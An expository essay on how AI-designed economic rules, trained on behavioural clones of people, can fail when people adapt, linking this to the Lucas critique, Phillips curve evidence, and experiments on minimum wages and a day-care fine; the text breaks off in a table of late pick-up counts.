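# How AI-designed rules change the behaviour of the people they were modelled on

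## Rules designed on models of people, and why the people may change

In economics, a mechanism is a fixed procedure that turns what people do into what they receive. Tax schedules, auctions and formulas for dividing a shared fund are all mechanisms. The planner is whoever chooses the mechanism, but people remain free to decide how to act under it. A government can set the tax rate, for example, but not the number of hours anyone works. To choose between two mechanisms, the planner therefore needs to forecast what people will do under each. The planner makes this forecast with a human model, which can be a set of equations, a crowd of simulated agents or a neural network.

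Rule designers long modelled people as rational and self-interested. This model gives some exact results. For example, if the highest bidder in an auction pays only the second-highest bid, a rational bidder does best by bidding what the item is worth to them. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review of AI methods for designing such rules, points out that these exact results are limited. Even the sale of two items to two bidders is only partly solved, and real people depart from the rational model anyway. In the approach it reviews, an AI system tries many candidate rules on simulated people and keeps the one that works best. This search takes few resources and can find rules that no economist would have written down. However, its results are only as good as the simulated people, and real people may stop resembling the simulation once the rule is in force.

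### The public goods game

Much of the experimental work uses one game. Four players receive 10 coins each. Each player privately decides how many coins to put into a common fund and keeps the rest. The experimenter multiplies the fund by 1.6 and shares it equally among the four, regardless of how much each put in.

If everyone gives everything, the fund holds 40 coins, grows to 64 and pays 16 to each player. If one player keeps their 10 coins while the other three give theirs, the fund holds 30, grows to 48 and pays 12 to each player. The player who gave nothing then ends with 22 coins and the others with 12. The table shows what one player earns, depending on what the other three do.

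| | The other three give all | The other three keep all |
|---|---|---|
| Player gives 10 coins | 16 | 4 |
| Player keeps 10 coins | 22 | 10 |

Keeping the coins pays 6 more in either column because each coin put in the fund becomes 1.6 coins, of which only 0.4 comes back to the giver. *Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms* gives the general formula: a player with ω coins who contributes x earns ω − x + β × (total contributions), where β is the return per coin, here 0.4. Giving nothing is best for the individual as long as β is below 1, while giving everything is best for the group as long as β times the number of players is above 1. With equal sharing, both conditions hold whenever the multiplier is between 1 and the number of players, which *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* gives as the condition for a social dilemma.

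A sharing rule can change what people do within ten rounds. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) ran ten-round games with real players, whose contributions started above zero but drifted towards it under equal sharing. Contributions rose under a different rule, which returned to each player 1.6 times their own contribution. The experimenters had explained the game but not the sharing rules, which players had to work out from their payouts.

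### The design loop

The same paper sets out the procedure that most AI-designed rules follow in some form. Its steps are Acquire, Model, Optimize and Repeat, with a test on new people before each repetition.

*Acquire.* The designers record people playing the game under a variety of rules.

*Model.* The designers fit a model of human behaviour to the recordings, usually by imitation learning. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) distinguishes this from reinforcement learning by the kind of feedback used, which is demonstrations of how to act in imitation learning and a reward for acting well in reinforcement learning. The simplest form of imitation learning, behavioural cloning, trains a network to predict what people will do. For the sharing game, the network takes in each player's endowment, last contribution and last payout, along with a memory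 of earlier rounds, and outputs a probability for each possible contribution from 0 to 10 coins. Training adjusts the network until those probabilities fit what people did. This produces a behavioural clone without anyone having to specify what the people wanted.

*Optimize.* A second network now acts as planner. It divides the fund, four clones respond, and the simulated game runs to its end and yields a score, such as total earnings or the number of clones that would vote for the rule. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the planner towards divisions that scored higher, and the cycle repeats thousands of times. The main reason for using clones is that doing this with live participants would cost far too much.

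*Test and repeat.* New participants play under the finished rule. The designers can then add these games to the training data, train a better clone, and repeat the process.

*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) extends the search for allocation rules to networks in which each individual is also a local pool of resources.

Cloning has a well-known weakness even before a new rule is introduced. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, explains that a clone can imitate people very accurately in the situations they got themselves into and still go badly wrong when it runs on its own. Its early choices determine the later situations, so small errors can lead it into situations its examples don't cover. The design loop makes this worse because the planner looks for rules unlike the recorded ones.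 A search that keeps the highest-scoring rule will also tend to keep rules that score highly because the clone mispredicts how people would respond to them. Koster, Balaguer and their co-authors were aware that their planner could produce payouts outside the human data, which required the clones "to generalize beyond the training dataset".

### What a designer can assume about behaviour

A designer can make three assumptions about people, each weaker than the last.

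The crudest assumption is that behaviour is fixed. If players give 4 coins on average under equal sharing, the designer assumes the same average under every other rule and recalculates only who receives what. In the ten-round games, contributions fell under one rule and rose under the other, which rules this assumption out.

A more reasonable assumption is that people have a fixed response function, f, which describes how their behaviour depends on the situation and the rule in force. A player's contribution is f(s), where s is everything the player has seen so far: endowments, contributions and payouts. A new rule changes the payouts, and therefore the contributions, but f stays the same. Behavioural clones fit this assumption exactly, because the network's weights do not change after training. The rule is not an input and affects the clone only through the payouts, so a clone can respond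 to a rule that is not in the recordings. If people in the data gave more after rounds in which giving had paid, their clone will give more under any rule that makes giving pay. The function can also include some learning, because the clone's memory covers the earlier rounds of the game.

Rules designed on models of people can work well when applied to real people. In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024) trained models to imitate players who shared a renewable pool, then tried an AI-designed rule on new participants. Earnings and inequality in the human games overlapped closely with those in the simulations.

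The least restrictive assumption is that the response function itself depends on the rule, so a person under rule m follows f_m. Suppose two players have identical histories on the screen, each having given 10 coins and got 12 back, round after round. One has played under this rule for months and has heard from others that giving 5 coins is enough to avoid a penalty. The other started today. They may well act differently in the next round, but the clone has the same inputs for both, so it predicts the same action. More recordings from the old rules would not help, because the difference appears only under the new one. In economics, this problem is known from the Lucas critique, which warns that relationships measured under one policy may not hold under another. Machine learning theorists study a version of it as performative prediction.

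Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, give the distinction a mathematical form, though their examples are driving and medicine. In their main setting, the expert to be imitated follows the same policy in training and in use, and only the surroundings differ. This corresponds to the fixed response function. Even then, unlimited recordings cannot determine what the expert would do in situations that never came up in training. They propose a clone that stops as soon as other policies, equally consistent with the recordings, disagree with it. They also treat the case in which the expert's policy differs between training and use, where the guarantees weaken as the difference grows.

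### Extrapolation error, adaptation and carry-over

When a human model fails under a new rule, the people may or may not have changed.

Extrapolation error is the model's error about a new rule that is present from people's first contact with it. The model mispredicts people who have not changed, because it had no data on how they behave under such a rule. For example, *How the incentive to contribute affects contributions* measured giving in a public goods game at many different returns per coin. Average contributions rose steeply as the return went from about 0.37 to 0.55, then more slowly, and hardly at all above about 0.7. A designer with data only from the steep part would extend the line and predict large gains from raising the return to 0.8, but contributions would fall short of that prediction from the first round.

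Flexible models seem especially prone to this. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (2022) compared methods of predicting how people value simple two-outcome lotteries, training each method on one set of data and testing it on another. Economic models transferred more reliably than two popular black-box algorithms. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, adds that the black boxes predicted better within a single set of data, and that the economic models did better where the test lotteries differed from the training lotteries. A behavioural clone is a black box of this kind, so high accuracy on held-out games played under the old rules is weak evidence that it will predict behaviour well under a new rule.

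Adaptation is a change in behaviour as people learn a rule or find ways to profit from it, while their goals stay the same. For example, a taxpayer might study a new schedule and move income from one year to the next, or a player might discover the smallest contribution that escapes a penalty. Adaptation grows with exposure, so a model that is accurate in the first week can be wrong by the second year. Where people learn within a few rounds, adaptation is hard to tell apart from extrapolation error unless the designers look at people's first choices separately.

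Carry-over is an effect of a rule on behaviour that remains after the rule is removed, or that appears in situations the rule never covered. Players who have played under a rule that punishes low contributions might go on giving when equal sharing returns, or might give less than before because they now expect a reward for giving. Experimenters often treat carry-over as a nuisance. In the main experiments of the 2022 study, each group played under two rules in turn, and the order varied between groups so that leftover effects of one rule would not favour the other. This is a sound way to make the comparison fair, but it averages out carry-over without measuring it.

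Groups can also surprise a designer when the model has every individual's response function exactly right. One cause is a jump between equilibria, which are states in which nobody gains by changing their own behaviour alone. If players care only about their own coins, the standard public goods game has only one equilibrium, in which everyone gives nothing. A threshold version can have more. Suppose four players hold 10 coins each, and each receives 8 coins if the group gives at least 20 in total. If the others give nothing, a single player cannot reach 20 and does best to give nothing too, so everyone ends with 10. If the other three give 5 each, the fourth does best to give the missing 5 and receive 8, so everyone ends with 13. Both states are equilibria. Recordings from groups stuck at zero contain almost no information about the other state, yet a modest subsidy or a public announcement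 might tip the group into it. Tacchetti and his co-authors give the example of the telephone, which spread suddenly once enough people owned one.

The other cause is a change in who takes part. Suppose two players always give 8 coins and two always give 2, so the average is 5. If a new rule drives out the two low givers, the average becomes 8, although nobody has changed their behaviour. In the shared-pool experiment, one comparison rule allocated resources in proportion to what each player had last returned, so a player who returned nothing got nothing from then on. At least one player was still active at the end of 60% of those games, but no game ended with all four active. People also choose their rules when they can. Koster, Pîslar and their co-authors cite experiments in which participants opted into games that allowed them to punish free riders. A model of the people who were there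 at the start may therefore not describe the people who take part under the new rule.

### A model that needs the rule it is meant to help find

This leads to a circular problem, which Tacchetti and colleagues call a "general paradox" of designing mechanisms around people. To find a good rule, the planner needs a good model of how people behave under it, but training that model requires recordings of people already living under the rule. The existing recordings come from other rules, quite possibly bad ones. Goel and colleagues' method has the same problem, since it requires recordings of the situations the same expert gets into in the new environment, though not of the expert's actions.

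The review considers two ways of predicting behaviour under an untried rule and finds that both can do quite poorly outside their data. Imitation-based models, such as clones, carry forward patterns from past interactions. Those patterns come from the equilibrium the group was in at the time, so the models do not account for equilibrium effects like the telephone's.

Incentive-based models try to infer what people want, then work out what self-interested people with those wants would do under the new rule. *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues) describes the inference task as finding the utility functions under which the observed behaviour would be rational. If people's wants stay the same when the rule changes, this approach should extrapolate better than imitation. But behaviour in equilibrium reveals few of those wants,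 because people seldom make the choices that would distinguish one set of wants from another. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2025) shows formally that a single equilibrium can be consistent with many different reward functions.

In the public goods game, two models of a player can fit the same data perfectly and predict opposite behaviour under a new rule. Suppose everyone gives nothing under the ordinary rule. A purely selfish player would do that, and so would a player who values a coin in someone else's pocket at 0.4 of a coin in their own. For the second player, giving one coin returns 0.4 directly and 1.2 to the other three, worth 0.48, for a total of 0.88, which is less than the coin. Now suppose the planner tops up the fund so that it multiplies contributions by 2.4. The selfish player gets back 0.6 per coin and still gives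 nothing. The other player gets 0.6 plus 0.4 × 1.8, or 1.32, and gives everything.

One practical response is to alternate between modelling people and improving the rule many times, in small steps. In *HCMD-zero*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) began with an untrained planner that shared out the fund arbitrarily, and recorded people playing under it. They trained models to imitate those players, improved the rule somewhat, and recruited people again to play under the new version. They chose imitation because they did not want to assume anything about people's goals, which might differ between contributing and voting. After seven rounds, the rule won 54.3% of the votes against a strong human-designed alternative, a result that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

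Their records also show the human model going out of date, with each clone predicting games played under later rules progressively worse. On the fourth set of games, the normalised prediction error for contributions was 23.3% for the clone from the second round and 13.8% for the clone from the third. Balaguer and colleagues take this as a sign that behaviour shifted with the rule, which is plausible given how strongly rules affect contributions. But the comparison overstates the shift somewhat, because each later clone had more data to learn from, and the clone used as the baseline was trained on the same games used to score it. The figures also cannot separate the clones' errors in extrapolating to new rules from changes in how people behaved.

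The more the planner changes the rule at each revision, the further the clones must extrapolate, but smaller changes require designers to recruit more people. This experiment, on a ten-round game with coins, needed 1,656 participants and cost about $40,000. If people adapt about as fast as the planner does, the rule will always suit their earlier behaviour. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a remedy in which simulated players adapt to each candidate rule before the planner revises it, though this needs a model of how people learn as well as how they act. The loop also requires people to live under unfinished rules. Balaguer and colleagues consider the method viable only where that is safe, and suggest that for real problems designers may have to exclude harmful rules in advance, for instance by starting from a rule already trained in simulation.

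## The Phillips curve and the Lucas critique

Economists met this problem long before anyone trained a behavioural clone. In their best-known case, the model of human behaviour was a single curve, which A. W. Phillips fitted in 1958 to British records of wages and unemployment from 1861 to 1913. Wages had risen faster in years of low unemployment, and data from later decades lay close to the same curve. In 1960 Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow drew a similar curve for American prices and called it a "menu of choice between different degrees of unemployment and price stability". A government that takes the menu literally can choose lower unemployment in exchange for higher inflation.

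Historians disagree about how many economists took the Phillips curve literally. The Banque de France economist Vansteenberghe (2026), in *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule*, notes that Phillips called his own policy conclusions tentative. Samuelson and Solow ran no regression, and they warned that policy might itself shift the curve. But by the 1970s, the large statistical models that economists used to compare policies all contained some version of it. The economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), complained that simulations with these models had made the case for sustained inflation respectable again. He argued that such simulations could, in principle, give no useful information about what a new policy would do.

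### A worked example

Suppose unemployment is 6% whenever inflation matches what people expected, and falls by half a point for each point of unexpected inflation:

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

Only unexpected inflation matters, because sellers know their own prices better than they know prices in general. A baker who sees the price of bread rise by 5% cannot tell at once whether people want more bread or whether prices are rising everywhere. If the baker expected 5% inflation, he has no reason to bake more. If he expected less, he attributes part of the rise to extra demand, bakes more and hires help.

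Now suppose an economist has data from a period when people always expected 2% inflation, while actual inflation moved between 0% and 4%. The data fit the line unemployment = 7 − 0.5 × inflation perfectly. The economist extends the line and tells the government that 6% inflation will bring unemployment down to 4%, two points lower than at 2% inflation.

| Inflation | Unemployment if people expect 2% | Unemployment if people expect 6% |
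|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 8% |
| 6% | 4% | 6% |
| 10% | 2% | 4% |

At first the forecast is right, and unemployment falls to 4%. Then people come to expect 6% inflation, and unemployment goes back to 6%. Inflation is now three times as high as it was, with no gain in jobs. To get unemployment down to 4% again, the government would need 10% inflation. If it returns to 2% inflation, unemployment will rise to 8% until expectations come down too.

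More data from the old period would not have helped, because expected inflation was 2% in every year and its effect was included in the constant. The 7 in the economist's equation is 6 plus half of 2. This is a case of adaptation, since only people's forecasts have changed. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had made the argument about expectations in the late 1960s. In Friedman's version, there is always a temporary trade-off between inflation and unemployment but never a permanent one.

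### Behaviour that depends on the policy rule

Lucas generalised the point to every model of this type. Such models describe the economy by an equation of the form

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ)

Here yₜ is the state of the economy in period t, xₜ is whatever the government sets, such as a tax rate or the money supply, and εₜ is a random shock. The parameters θ describe how people behave, for instance how much of an extra pound of income they spend. Economists estimated θ from past data, put in a different series of x, and read off the result. But people decide what to spend, produce or invest partly by looking ahead, and what lies ahead depends on how the government acts. Lucas therefore wrote policy as a rule of its own, with parameters λ and random departures ηₜ:

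xₜ = G(yₜ, λ, ηₜ)

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ(λ), εₜ)

The only change to F is that θ has become θ(λ). A new policy is a new λ, which alters both the government's actions and the way people respond to them. The old method included only the first effect because it used the same response function for people under every policy.

In the worked example only the constant changed, but a change of policy can also alter the slope. In Lucas's model of the Phillips curve, sellers treat a fraction τ²/(σ² + τ²) of any unexpected price rise as specific to their own market. The variance τ² measures how much individual prices move relative to the general level, and σ² measures how unpredictable the general level is. If both equal 1, sellers attribute half of the surprise to their own market and raise output accordingly. If erratic policy raises σ² to 4, they attribute only a fifth to it, and the same surprise has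 40% of its former effect on output. A government that tries to raise output by causing more price surprises therefore weakens sellers' response to them.

Lucas's tax example shows how large the error can be. An investment tax credit refunds part of what a firm spends on new equipment. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effect of such credits by assuming that firms expect every change to be permanent. But a firm that expects the credit to disappear next year has a strong reason to buy now. Lucas considered a credit that is typically off for five years and then on for one, with a cost of capital of 14% and depreciation of 15% a year. Switching the credit on raised the desired stock of equipment by about 4.5 times as much as it would have if firms had expected the credit to be permanent. The refund is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from firms' beliefs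 about the rule.

The models' good forecasting record did not show that they could predict the effects of new policies. Forecasters kept adjusting their equations to recent errors, which is a sensible way to predict the next quarter while the parameters θ drift, but gives no information about where θ will go under an untried policy. Lucas also argued that a new policy can change behaviour immediately. If a government announces a temporary income tax surcharge, people will largely maintain their spending, so the share of after-tax income they spend will jump at once.

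Lucas claimed little originality for the argument and credited Frank Knight, John Muth, Friedman, Jacob Marschak and Jan Tinbergen. The Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch had set out much of the logic in 1938. Lucas's new contribution in 1976 was to show, equation by equation, that the argument undermined the models then guiding policy.

Lucas thought planners could forecast how people would respond to a rule, provided people understood it and expected it to last. He concluded that policy makers who want to predict how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence". The 2022 study by Koster, Balaguer and colleagues did not meet this condition, because players had to infer the sharing rule.

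### Deep parameters and their critics

Economists responded by looking for parameters that do not depend on λ. They called these deep parameters, and the usual candidates are people's preferences and the technology available to firms. The modeller specifies what households and firms want and can do, and estimates those quantities from data recorded under the old rule. The modeller then writes down the new rule and solves for the behaviour it would produce. The solution usually assumes rational expectations, meaning that people's forecasts are right on average given the rule and everyone's response to it. In the worked example, the modeller would keep the 6 and the 0.5, set expected inflation to 6%, and correctly forecast unemployment of 6%. Incentive-based models of players in a game are built the same way.

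It is hard to know which parameters are deep. The 0.5 in the worked example looked deep, but in Lucas's own model it would change with the volatility of inflation. Many of the models that economists built in response to the critique have a similar problem. They assume that a fixed share of firms can change their prices in any quarter, and several influential studies treated this share as a basic fact about firms. Vansteenberghe cites research finding that the euro area's curve steepened temporarily in 2021 and 2022 because firms began to change prices more often. The share therefore depended on firms' decisions, which responded to inflation.

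Preferences may also change. If a fine or a subsidy changes what people consider fair, as some experiments suggest, then the taste parameters are also functions of λ, and a model built on them will fail in the same way the Phillips curve did. Lucas's argument doesn't rule this out, because he takes tastes as given and traces what happens when forecasts change.

Learning raises a separate problem, because rational expectations describe the forecasts people eventually reach, but not how long they take to reach them or whether everyone reaches the same ones. Economists usually credit the steadiness of long-run inflation expectations to central banks' announced targets. According to Vansteenberghe, work by Malmendier and Nagel (2026) shows that learning from experience can produce the same steadiness. If people learn this way, two generations with identical tastes could respond differently to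 the same policy. A planner can re-estimate the model after every change, as a lender retrains a credit-scoring model, but the new estimates will only describe behaviour under rules that people have already lived with.

### Tests of stability and what they can detect

Hardly anyone disputes the Lucas critique in theory, but economists disagree about how large its effects are. The disagreement began because simple models without expectations often fitted the data about equally well before and after 1980, even though the US central bank clearly changed its behaviour around then. By one estimate, it set interest rates 0.81 percentage points higher for each extra point of inflation in 1960–1979, and 1.53 points higher in 1987–1997.

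In *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models* (2002; journal version 2005), Rudebusch investigated this with artificial economies in which the critique was true by construction. The people in them knew the policy rule and looked ahead, to a degree that varied between versions. Each simulated history ran for 120 quarters under a rule like the earlier American one, then 120 under a rule like the later one. Rudebusch fitted a simple backward-looking model to the output and applied a Chow test, which checks whether the coefficients in the two halves differ by more than chance would explain. The test was set to raise a false alarm 5% of the time. It typically found a break in about 6% of the 5,000 histories run for each combination of economy and rules, and in 15.8% at most. When Rudebusch roughly doubled the economy's sensitivity to interest rates, the highest figure was still only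 45.4%.

A test may almost never detect a real change because the test is weak or because the change is small. Rudebusch argued that the change was small, since the average coefficients differed little from one rule to another. The same kind of test had also rejected stability for several other models, including some that economists had built on deep parameters to escape the critique. Those rejections are a problem for such models, though they may only mean that the economists had described preferences and technology badly.

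Lindé (2001) had run a similar exercise and reached the opposite view. In Lindé's artificial economy the relationships shifted considerably when policy changed, yet the standard test could not detect the shift in samples of realistic length. Rudebusch objected that this economy was a poor match for the real one and that its policy rules were of doubtful relevance. The objection has some force, but it concerns how much behaviour changed and doesn't address the weakness of the tests. Surico and Lubik (2010), in *The Lucas critique and the stability of empirical models*, simulated a change of policy rule and found that it altered the size of the random errors as well as the coefficients. The standard Chow test assumes that the size of the errors stays constant, so its results become unreliable when the policy rule changes in this way. Passing a stability test therefore seems to be weak evidence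 that people would respond to a new rule as they did to the old one.

Rudebusch's result is also narrower than its reputation. Rudebusch left changes in the central bank's inflation target out of the simulations because they would shift the constants in the equations, an "obvious Lucas critique effect". The move from 2% to 6% in the worked example is such a change. The finding therefore applies to how strongly a central bank reacts to events, within the range of rules that the United States had tried. An AI planner is built to find rules outside that range, and Rudebusch warned against relying on the result for those.

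McLeay and Tenreyro (2020), whose argument Vansteenberghe sets out, apply the Lucas critique to the Phillips curve itself, which has looked much flatter in American data since the 1980s. If a central bank offsets every swing in demand before inflation can move, the remaining variation comes from other disturbances, such as a jump in costs, which raises inflation while the bank lets output fall. A regression of inflation on output will then give a flat or negative slope. In McLeay and Tenreyro's numerical example the estimated slope is −1/6, although the true slope is positive. Firms would still raise prices faster if the bank let demand run high, but the bank never does. On their account the estimate depends on the policy rule, as Lucas warned, even though no firm or household has changed its behaviour.

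The flattening has other explanations. Del Negro and colleagues (2020) concluded that the true slope fell substantially after 1990. Hazell and colleagues (2022) compared regions of the United States, which share a central bank, and found only a modest decline in the slope. They attribute most of the fall in inflation in the early 1980s to changed expectations about long-run policy, which is the worked example in reverse. In October 2026, Vansteenberghe judged that seventy years of work had settled the sign of the slope and its rough size in the era of inflation targets. No study has yet found a slope known to survive a change of rule, which is what a planner needs. Data from past changes can refute a claim that a parameter is stable, but they cannot establish that it will withstand the next change.

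### When old estimates still serve

One defence of the old models is that people will not revise their expectations over a change too small to notice. Leeper and Zha (2003), in *Modest policy interventions*, worked out when this holds. They argue that the usual thought experiment is inconsistent, because the government permanently changes its rule when everyone had believed this to be impossible. In their model, people know that policy occasionally switches between two regimes, one with money growth of about 3% a year and one with about 13%. People cannot observe the regime, so they use Bayes' rule to infer it from money growth. An action by the central bank then has a direct effect, which the old model predicts correctly, and a further effect if it leads people to think the regime has changed.

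Leeper and Zha compared two ways of delivering the same total stimulus when people were initially 98% confident that they were in the low-growth regime. In the first, the bank added two-thirds of a standard deviation to money growth every month for four years. Confidence in the low-growth regime fell to 4%, and the change in beliefs lowered output by nearly 4%, which wiped out the direct gain. In the second, the bank added eight standard deviations a month for four months and then stopped. People quickly decided that the regime had changed, but changed their minds back once money growth returned to normal. After four years, the effect of beliefs on output was about a twentieth of its size in the first case, so the persistence of the stimulus mattered more than its monthly size. The effect also depended on the distance between the regimes. When they were closer together, at 6.4% and 9.4%,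 the four-year stimulus hardly moved beliefs.

They propose a warning sign for practical use. The analyst compares the direct effect of an action with the normal variation in such effects. If the effect is about two standard deviations or more, people may start to suspect a new regime, and the old model's forecast becomes doubtful. Many of the actions that the US central bank routinely considers fall below this threshold.

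Recent work sets similar limits on the defence. Wang (2026), in *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models*, considers it weakest when departures from the usual policy are large, persistent and all in one direction. As an example, Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, calculated the best path for American interest rates over the eight quarters from the start of 2006, assuming that each move would surprise the public. The path needed large surprises for several quarters in a row, and people would presumably have come to expect them.

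The defence does little to help the designer of a new tax schedule or sharing rule, since such a rule is meant to last. It also suggests that short trials can mislead, because people may treat a trial as temporary and respond to it differently than they would to a permanent rule. The investment tax credit shows that a temporary version can have a much larger effect than a permanent one.

McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, offer a way to evaluate larger changes without a full model of preferences. The method assumes that policy affects people only through the path they expect for the policy instrument, such as the interest rate. Under this invariance condition, people respond the same way to high rates next quarter whether those rates come from a new rule or from a one-off decision under the old rule.

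Suppose that, after an oil shock, a new rule would put interest rates 1 point higher this quarter and half a point higher next quarter than the old rule would. Suppose past data also contain two kinds of surprise: one that raised rates by a point at once and then faded, and an announcement that rates would be a point higher next quarter. Adding the effects of the first surprise to half the effects of the second reproduces the path expected under the new rule and, if the condition holds, people's response to it. The Lucas critique does not apply to this calculation, because people expect the whole path from the start.

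The method needs a separate kind of surprise for every quarter of the path, and real data supply only a few. With two kinds, McKay and Wolf could approximate most of the interest-rate rules they tried quite closely, but not a rule that holds the rate fixed. The condition itself fails when people read information into policy. Sellers in Lucas's model of the Phillips curve do this when they estimate how much of a price rise is general inflation. Players might do it too, if they take a new sharing rule as a sign of what the others think is fair. Behavioural clones require an even stricter assumption, because they have no separate information about the payouts people expect under the new rule. McKay and Wolf's method also assumes that effects are proportional to their causes around a fixed long-run average, so it is suitable for comparing ways of steadying the economy, but not for studying a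 change in the inflation target like the one in the worked example.

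## A temporary minimum wage, a day-care fine and other experiments on rule changes

Economists who study inflation can only use policy changes that actually happened, and these often coincide with other events, such as an oil shock. An experimenter can change one rule, keep everything else the same, and later withdraw the rule. In several experiments, people did not go back to their earlier behaviour after the rule was withdrawn, which suggests that behaviour depends on more than the rule in force.

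### A minimum wage in a laboratory labour market

Falk, Fehr and Zehnder (2006), in *Fairness Perceptions and Reservation Wages*, set up small labour markets with 240 students in Zurich. Each of the ten sessions had six firms and eighteen workers. In every period a computer matched each firm with three workers at random, and the firm offered all three the same wage. The first worker a firm hired brought in 390 points of revenue, the second 350 and the third 260. Workers earned the wage if they took the job and nothing that period if they refused.

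Before seeing the offer, each worker privately stated the lowest wage they would accept, which economists call a reservation wage. The computer then used that figure to accept or reject the offer for them. Someone who cares only about money should state zero, because any wage is better than nothing and a higher figure only risks losing the job.

Every session had 15 periods without a minimum wage and 15 with a minimum of 220 points. Five sessions introduced the minimum halfway through, and the other five started with it and removed it halfway through.

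| | Introduced: before | Introduced: with minimum | Removed: with minimum | Removed: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average wage paid | 188 | 238 | 238 | 213 |
| Average reservation wage | 145 | 223 | 223 | 157 |
| Workers hired per firm (of 3) | 2.10 | 2.39 | 2.30 | 2.27 |

If all players had been purely selfish, firms would have paid 0 or 1 point without a minimum wage and exactly 220 points with one, and every worker would have had a job. Instead, workers demanded substantial wages from the start, and each extra point on a worker's reservation wage was associated with about half a point less in earnings.

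Workers demanded higher wages once a minimum wage of 220 was in force. Before it, only 9% of reservation wages, the lowest wages workers would accept, were 220 or higher. Under it, 49% were above 220. Firms had to meet these higher demands, so only 7% of the wages they paid were exactly at the minimum, although 92% had been below it before.

One reason may be that a wage of 220 looks generous from a firm that could have offered 150, but not from a firm that has no choice. Falk and Fehr had found this kind of reaction in an earlier experiment, in which one player proposed how to split $10 and the other could reject the split, leaving both with nothing. When the proposer kept $8, 44% of responders refused if the proposer could have offered an equal split, compared with 9% if the only alternative was for the proposer to keep everything.

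Once the minimum was gone, demands fell only part of the way back, whereas this explanation predicts a full return, because a firm that pays 220 is again doing so by choice. The median reservation wage was 200 after removal, compared with 150 in the sessions that had not yet had a minimum, and firms paid 25 points more. Falk and colleagues suggest that workers had come to feel entitled to high wages. If so, the feeling was far from universal, because the share of reservation wages below 30 also rose, from 10% to 17%. That rise is why the average increased by only 12 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

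No group went through all three phases. The "before" figures come from the first half of five sessions and the "after" figures from the second half of the other five, when the players had 15 more periods of experience. A session with no minimum wage in either half would have shown the effect of experience alone, but the experiment had none. Still, experience seems unlikely to explain the difference between the figures, since average wages under the minimum were the same whether it came first or second.

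### What happened to employment

The minimum wage raised employment by 0.29 workers per firm, even though it made workers more expensive, because each firm had to pay all its workers the same wage. Suppose a firm's three workers would accept wages of 0, 10 and 100 points. Hiring the first two costs 20 in total, and hiring all three costs 300. The third worker adds 280 to the wage bill but only 260 to revenue, so the firm stops at two. With a minimum wage of 220, two workers cost 440 and three cost 660. The third now adds 220 to the wage bill, which is less than the 260 in revenue, so the firm hires all three.

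But suppose the minimum also leads the most demanding worker to hold out for 240. Hiring all three then costs 720, so the third worker again adds 280 to the wage bill and the firm goes back to hiring two. The effect on employment therefore depends on how much the minimum changes reservation wages.

A planner with data only from before the minimum wage could not have known this. About 91% of the reservation wages recorded then were below 220, so the planner would have predicted that if every firm offered 220 to all three workers, each firm would hire about 2.7 of them on average. That is a gain of 0.6 workers per firm, roughly twice the actual gain. The planner would also have expected employment to fall back when the minimum was removed, but it hardly changed.

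The design partly identifies what changed in the workers. Their forecasts of what firms would offer cannot explain the higher demands, because a worker who wants only money should state a reservation wage of zero whatever the forecast. Either their idea of a fair wage changed, which most economists would count among the deep parameters, or the number 220 simply acted as an anchor. In two further sessions, Falk and colleagues announced 220 as a guideline that firms were free to ignore. The average reservation wage rose from 115 to 154 and the average wage from 175 to 206, though almost no worker demanded more than 220. Mentioning the number therefore accounts for a good part of the effect, and making it binding adds to it.

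Falk and colleagues warn against expecting the same gain in employment outside the laboratory. The number of firms in their experiment was fixed, but the minimum wage cut profits so much that some real firms might have closed.

Other experiments have found mixed effects from removing a minimum wage. In *Minimum wage restrictions and employee effort in incomplete labor markets* (Owens and Kagel, 2010), workers chose how hard to work after seeing their wage. The minimum was much milder and would have affected 28% of the wages that firms had been offering. Over six sessions, introducing it raised the average wage from 59 to 70 on a scale of 0 to 100. Average effort rose from 29 to 35, but that increase was not statistically significant in those sessions alone. In six other sessions, removing the minimum had weaker effects than introducing it, as Falk and colleagues also found.

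Danz, Engelmann and Kübler (2020), in *Do Legal Standards Affect Ethical Concerns of Consumers?*, studied consumers instead of workers. Each of their 128 markets had one consumer, two firms and one worker per firm, and ran for 40 periods. Many consumers sometimes bought from the more expensive firm because it paid its worker more. They did this less after a minimum wage was introduced, and changes in prices and wages could not fully explain the drop. After a minimum wage was removed, consumers moved back towards considering fairness, but not enough to prevent workers' pay from falling.

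### A fine for late parents

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports the best-known field experiment on a temporary rule, run in 1998 at ten private day-care centres in Haifa. The centres closed at four in the afternoon. Some parents arrived late, so a teacher had to stay with the children, but the contract set no penalty for this. Gneezy and Rustichini counted late pick-ups for four weeks. Six randomly chosen centres then posted a notice announcing a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of more than ten minutes, while the other four had no fine. The fine was small compared with the monthly fee of 1,400 shekels, and less than a babysitter earned in an hour. At the start of week 17, the six centres cancelled the fine without explanation.

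The weekly counts give these averages:

| Late pick-ups per centre per week | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Week 5, first week of the fine | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| Weeks 6–8 | 14.2 | 9.8 |
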